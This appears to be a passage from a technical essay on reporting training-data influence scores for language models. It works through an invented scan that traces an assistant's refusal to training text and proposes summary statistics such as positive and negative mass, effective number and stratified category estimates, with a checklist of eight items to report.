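A direct test would train the model with and without the ten listed passages and compare the log-probability of the exact reply. Suppose the difference were 1 nat, the generous total assumed earlier for all ten. The log-probability would also vary between training runs for unrelated reasons. If that variation had a standard deviation of 3 nats, researchers would need about 140 runs with the passages and 140 without them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

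Using the same seed and data order for each pair of runs could reduce that number considerably. Adding 50 extra copies of each passage could also do so by making the effect larger, but the result would then apply to a corpus in which those passages were common. If each additional copy has less effect than the one before, dividing the total effect by 50 would underestimate the effect of a single copy.

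## Reporting: how to summarise influence over the whole distribution

Testing a top list for a single answer could take hundreds of training runs, so most readers will have to judge the list by its scores. They can do that only if researchers also summarise the scores of the examples left off the list.

### A scan in which science fiction fills the top ten

Suppose an assistant refuses a request, and researchers want to know which training text contributed to its reply. They score one million sequences drawn at random from a corpus of one billion. In this invented example, the scores take only five values.

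| Kind of text | Sequences | Score of each | Sum | Share of positive mass | Share of net mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Ordinary dialogues | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 16.4% | 48% |
| Weakly related texts | 100,000 | 0.0005 | 50 | 82.0% | 238% |
| Texts that make the reply less likely | 100,000 | −0.0004 | −40 | | −190% |
| Everything else | 798,990 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

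The top ten sequences are all science fiction, and no other sequence in the scan is. Together they contribute 1 of the 61 units of positive mass, or 1.6 percent, while the dialogues contribute 10 units and the weakly related texts contribute 50. Measured against the net mass of 21, the top ten's share is 4.8 percent. A reader who saw only the top ten would probably conclude that the model learned to refuse from science fiction.

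Passages that account for a small share of the total influence can still have a large effect. If the scores are accurate and can be added together, one more copy of each of the ten passages would multiply the reply's probability by about 2.7.

### The effective number of sequences

The effective number of sequences summarises how widely the positive influence is spread:

effective number = (sum of the scores)² / (sum of the squared scores)

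If n sequences all have the same score s, the square of the total score divided by the sum of the squared scores is (ns)²/(ns²), which equals n. For unequal scores, this ratio gives the number of equally influential sequences that would be just as concentrated by this measure. Economists apply the same calculation to firms' market shares.

In the invented scan, the positive scores sum to 61. Their squares sum to 0.1 for the science fiction, 0.1 for the dialogues and 0.025 for the weakly related texts, or 0.225 in all. The effective number is 61²/0.225, or about 16,500.

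The effective number depends heavily on the largest scores because it is computed from their squares. The ten science-fiction passages hold 1.6 percent of the positive mass but 44 percent of the sum of squares, and without them the effective number would be 28,800. Adding a single sequence with a score of 1 would reduce the effective number from 16,500 to about 3,100, although that sequence would hold only 1.6 percent of the mass. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 2 or less, the effective number can therefore vary widely between scans, so it should accompany the ranked curve rather than replace it.

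The Gini coefficient is a more familiar summary. It is 0 when all values are equal and close to 1 when a few values make up nearly all of the total. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) used it to summarise how much a small base model's predictions differed from a larger reasoning model's at each token of the small model's answers to maths problems. This quantity is also heavy-tailed, and its Gini coefficient averaged 0.936 over six benchmarks.

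Shen and colleagues also published the Lorenz curves and compared the top tokens with a baseline. Words used to plan the next step made up 14.1 percent of the top 1 percent of tokens, against 1.9 percent of all tokens. Reporting both percentages lets readers see that planning words were about seven times as common among the top tokens as overall, but that most of the top tokens were not planning words.

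For influence scores, the Gini coefficient depends heavily on which sequences researchers count. In the invented scan, it is 0.92 if they count all million sequences and set negative scores to zero, but 0.17 if they count only the 101,010 sequences with positive scores. The effective number is 16,500 in both cases, because zeros add nothing to either sum in its formula.

### Eight things to report

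| Item | In the invented scan | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| How the researchers chose the query | One refusal, chosen because it was striking | Taking a showcase answer for a typical one |
| Fraction of the corpus scanned, and how they drew it | A random 0.1 percent | Assuming that the list contains the most influential text in the corpus |
| Full ranked curve | Steps at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.0005, then zero, then −0.0004 | Assuming that influence stops where the list does |
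| Positive and negative mass | 61 and −40 | Missing a large opposing effect |
| Top shares, with uncertainty | Top ten: 1.6 percent of positive mass | Confusing a high rank with a large part of the total |
| Mass by category of text | Science fiction 1, dialogues 10, weakly related texts 50 | Taking the theme of the list for the theme of the whole |
| Random samples from several rank bands | Ten texts from each group with a non-zero score | Assuming that a theme continues further down, or that it doesn't |
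| Every filter applied before display | Removed results, cropping and skipped ranks | Crediting the ranking with relevance that the editing produced |

The uncertainty of a top share depends on whether it describes the scored sample or the whole corpus. The ten passages hold exactly 1.6 percent of the positive mass in this sample, but another random million sequences from the same corpus might contain more or fewer passages that score 0.1. A count of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 5 to 18 per million, so such passages could hold 0.8 to 3 percent of the positive mass in the corpus.

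Even that range is too narrow if the corpus contains rare sequences with much higher scores. Resampling the measured scores, a common way to calculate uncertainty, has the same weakness because it can never produce a score above the largest one observed. It also doesn't correct top shares, which are biased downward when the tail is heavy. Repeating the scan with another seed or method would show how much the results depend on errors in the scores themselves.

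### Estimating the mass of a category

The scan gives every sequence a score, but someone still has to decide what each text is about. Reading a million texts is impractical. Researchers can instead divide the ranking into bands, label a random sample from each band and scale up the results. This is called stratified sampling. If a band contains N sequences and the researchers label n of them, then

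category mass in the band ≈ (N/n) × (sum of the scores of labelled sequences in the category)

Adding the results for all bands gives the total. Suppose researchers want to know whether the model learned to refuse from texts, of any genre, in which somebody turns down a request. They label 1,210 sequences.

| Score of each | Sequences in the band | Labelled | Contain a refusal | Estimated mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
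| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 6 |
| 0.0005 | 100,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| −0.0004 | 100,000 | 500 | 100 | −8 |

Texts with a refusal have an estimated positive mass of 11.2, or 18 percent of the total, with a 95 percent interval of about 16 to 21 percent. They have about eleven times as much positive mass as science fiction but fill only two places in the top ten, so a reader who saw only that list would not pick refusal as its main theme.

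The negative band contains other texts with refusals, which make the reply less likely, so the category's net mass is only about 3.2, with an interval of 1.2 to 5.2. "Texts with a refusal" may be too broad a category. The researchers could check whether the positive and negative groups differ, for instance in whether the speaker refuses politely.

The same sample limits how much science fiction the researchers could have missed. They found none among the 200 dialogues or the 500 weakly related texts. With samples of that size, science fiction could still make up about 1.5 percent of the dialogue band and 0.6 percent of the weakly related band, at most, which would add no more than about 0.45 to its mass. The researchers could therefore report that science fiction holds between 1.6 and 2.4 percent of the positive mass.

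When influence is heavy-tailed, the labelled sample needs to include every sequence in the top band. Suppose the researchers had instead labelled 1,000 sequences chosen at random from the whole scan. They would have had a 99 percent chance of missing all ten science-fiction passages and estimating the mass of science fiction at zero. If the sample had included one of the passages, it would have stood for 1,000 sequences, and they would have estimated a mass of 100, more than the positive mass of the entire scan. Averaged over many random samples, the estimate would be right, but nearly every sample would give an estimate that is badly wrong. Labelling all ten passages takes a few minutes and removes this error.

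This works within a scan because the researchers already know which sequences score highest. They can't identify the top band in the unscored 99.9 percent of the corpus without scoring all of those sequences. They could use a method that needs less compute to find likely candidates and then score those in full, but a highly influential sequence that this method missed would cause the same problem as before.

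### Categories in recent studies

Sometimes the training data already includes the labels. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models that make predictions from tables and were trained on artificial data. Each training task has a record of the mechanisms that generated it, so researchers can add up the scores for each mechanism across the whole corpus. The paper treats even these scores as a hypothesis about influence, not as ground truth.

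Grouping web text requires a classifier. *GRASP* (2026) sorts pretraining documents by topic and format, averages the scores in each category and shows how the averages change during training. It also scales the positive and negative sides separately, so that neither hides the other. Averages are useful for deciding which kind of text to add, but they don't show where most of the influence came from. If the first three groups in the invented scan were the categories, science fiction would have 90 percent of the positive side by average and 1.6 percent by mass. Scaling each side to 100 percent would also hide the difference between a positive mass of 61 and a negative mass of 40.

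The summary also depends on how researchers sample the examples they scan. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* takes 100 examples from each of 26 domains, then shows which domains fill the top and bottom 5 percent. This gives small domains enough examples to study, but an estimate of mass would have to weight each example by the true size of its domain. Sindlinger and colleagues kept the corpus proportions when they sampled 5 million sentences for their grammar test. For facts, they added every sentence that stated the fact to a fixed sample of 5 million. This is a sensible way to test whether a method can find those sentences, but it would inflate their share of the total score unless researchers scaled the sample's score up to the size of the corpus.

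### What papers and libraries report now

No study discussed here appears to report all eight items, though most of the items appear in at least one. Grosse and colleagues come close. They printed their queries in full, gave the size of the scan, described their filter and plotted the share of positive mass held by each top percentage of sequences. But they discarded the negative mass and did not break down the total by category. The share held by the top 1 percent of sequences ranged from 12 to 52 percent across queries, which does not measure the uncertainty for any one query.

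The rule for choosing queries is easy to state and can change the result. Li and colleagues sampled queries at random. In Habibi and colleagues' work, refusals and harmless answers in the training data differed in average influence by 0.08 to 0.25 standard deviations when all the queries were harmful prompts, and by 0.72 when the queries also included harmless prompts.

Plots of the whole distribution mostly come from small fine-tuning experiments. *Small edits, large models* (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on 118 Wikipedia edits that promote animal welfare and 118 unrelated texts. One plot shows the influence of all 236 documents on questions about animal welfare and on general questions about the same subjects, averaged over five seeds. Most of the edits affected only the animal-welfare answers. Readers can see this across the whole collection, with the unrelated texts as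 a baseline. The ranking within the top ten varied modestly between seeds, so the pattern across the collection is more reliable than the ranking.

*AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), a study of language tutoring in African languages, also plots the scores of its fine-tuning examples and finds that most are positive. But it first averages each example's score over all the validation questions. An example that affects only one question in a hundred would appear with a hundredth of its score on that question, so a plot of averages cannot show how concentrated the influence on a single answer is.

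Papers report uncertainty more often for a method's quality than for its top shares. Li and colleagues resample queries to compute intervals for their accuracy measures. Panda and colleagues report how much scores vary between training runs, both for several top percentages and for the full dataset, which is close to what readers of a top list need.

Software makes some of these items easy to report. In the Bergson library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), one command returns the most and least influential examples for a query, and another saves the score of every sequence. A few more lines of code would print the positive mass, the negative mass and the effective number. Liu and colleagues compare four attribution libraries, including Bergson, on eight features such as gradient reuse and multi-GPU support, but none of the eight concerns how a library summarises scores.

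### Judging attribution by its use

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue for a more demanding standard, which is to judge attribution by whether it helps developers choose better pretraining data. A ranking applies only to the training run that produced it, but if researchers can work out which property made certain texts useful, developers can look for that property in new text.

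The proposed test uses two separate corpora. Researchers would find a promising property in the first, turn it into a filter and use it to select training data from the second. They would then compare the resulting model with models trained on data chosen by methods that need less computation, such as a quality classifier. Every method would get the same total amount of computation, including any used for attribution. If the attribution-based filters did no better, the argument would fail.

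This standard makes it clear when attribution has failed, which a page of striking examples does not. But Matlin and colleagues offer no new experiments, and their test addresses a different question from most lists of top examples. They point out that text that helped a model acquire an ability may be of little use once the model has it. A filter could therefore improve the next model without explaining why the current one refused a request, and a correct explanation of the refusal might not help anyone choose data. Their test is a good way to check whether a proposed property makes text useful, but it cannot establish what caused a past answer.

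Both purposes need more than a list of the top examples. A developer who removed science fiction because it filled the top ten would be acting on 1.6 percent of the total positive influence. Matlin and colleagues also ask researchers to report the signs, sizes and ranks of scores separately, because two sets of scores can rank examples almost identically but differ in which ones they mark as helpful.

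Reports should state which unit a ranked influence curve counts, because influence that looks diffuse across documents may be concentrated in a small fraction of their tokens. Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced toxic output from a 160-million-parameter model to its training documents. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. They then contrasted toxic with non-toxic queries and penalised clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2 percent of the total, during pretraining. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10.

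### Objections to reporting the whole distribution

Once researchers have run a scan, summarising it takes little extra time or storage. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, Li and colleagues spent about 200 hours on two GPUs preparing 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, then scored them all for 1,000 queries in 14 minutes. Storing the resulting 3.8 billion scores at four bytes each would take about 15 gigabytes, around 1 percent of the space the compressed gradients needed. Labelling the 1,210 texts in the worked example would take about 20 hours at a minute each.

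The objection is much stronger for whole pretraining corpora. Liu and colleagues report that their library is on average 3.2 times as fast as its fastest competitor, but a gain of that size does not make it practical to score billions of documents. Even so, reporting what fraction of the corpus the scan covered requires no extra computation.

A more serious objection is that the sums may have no causal meaning, since the effect of removing many examples together need not equal the sum of their individual effects. Mass describes the scores, and researchers should not present it as the predicted effect of removing a group. A top list has the same problem, because saying that ten passages explain an answer is also a claim about their combined effect.

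Summed scores predict real effects much better with some methods than with others. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned 400 copies of GPT-2, a small language model, to compare summed scores with the results of retraining. The table gives the average rank correlation over 50 queries.

| Method | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|
| MAGIC, which follows the whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE, which approximates the run in segments | 0.39 |
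| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

MAGIC's result means effects were close to additive in this experiment. The low correlation for EK-FAC must therefore come mostly from errors in the individual scores, which would also affect a list of top examples. MAGIC needs access to the training run and a lot of compute. The experiment covered only fine-tuning of a small model, and effects may be far less additive when many documents repeat the same fact.

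Researchers can also measure a rough version of the ranked curve by retraining. Li and colleagues removed different numbers of top-ranked or bottom-ranked sequences from the 232,585 used to train GPT-2. They then measured perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse, on ten test passages.

| Sequences removed | Change after removing the top-ranked | Change after removing the bottom-ranked |
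|---|---|---|
| 128 | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 1 percent | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 10 percent | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 25 percent | +13.11 | −4.25 |

The top 128 sequences account for only about 7 percent of the damage done by removing the top quarter. Most of the measured effect therefore comes from removing sequences ranked well below those a top list would show, and this result doesn't depend on adding up scores. Part of the damage comes from training for fewer steps on less data. The exact proportions are uncertain because there are only ten passages.

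Noise is the strongest reason to distrust the mass of small scores. Suppose every score in the invented scan had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.0001. About half of the 798,990 sequences with no influence would get small positive scores, adding about 32 to the positive mass. The top ten's share would fall from 1.6 to 1.1 percent, and the effective number would rise from 16,500 to about 37,500. The net mass would typically change by only about 0.1, which is a good reason to publish both totals.

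As with a top list, a second set of scores with independent errors would show how much of the total came from chance. Suppose the researchers used the first set to choose the sequences in each band and the second to add up their scores. The scores of the roughly 400,000 sequences that were positive only by chance would then sum to about zero instead of 32, while those of the 100,000 weakly related texts would still sum to about 50. This method would not remove errors common to both sets.

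Some evidence suggests that small scores are informative. Li and colleagues also trained 2,550 small models to measure the effects of removing 50 randomly chosen examples, one at a time. The examples' influence scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects. Because the researchers chose the examples before scoring them, the result does not depend on a few top-ranked examples. However, the full training set had only 1,024 examples, so the effect of removing one was unusually easy to detect.

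The last objection is that researchers get ideas from individual examples. Nobody looking at an effective number of 16,500 would think of science fiction, or of a training example in which an assistant adds a disclaimer and then complies with a harmful request. This is a good reason to keep publishing top examples. They would be more useful printed beside random samples from lower bands, because readers could see whether an idea fits the rest of the distribution. In the invented scan, ten of the dialogues would be enough to show that the science-fiction theme stops after tenth place.

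### Two sentences about the same scan

A researcher who had only the top list might write:

> The model learned to refuse from science fiction, which supplied all ten of its most influential training examples.

The scores for the invented scan support a different sentence:

> In a random 0.1 percent of the corpus, the ten sequences with the highest estimated influence on this reply were all science fiction and accounted for 1.6 percent of the total estimated positive influence. 1,000 ordinary dialogues accounted for 16 percent, and 100,000 weakly related texts accounted for 82 percent.

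The first sentence presents an estimated influence as a causal effect, which only a retraining test could justify. It also treats the highest-scoring passages in the scan as the highest-scoring in the whole corpus, which probably contains about 10,000 others with scores just as high.
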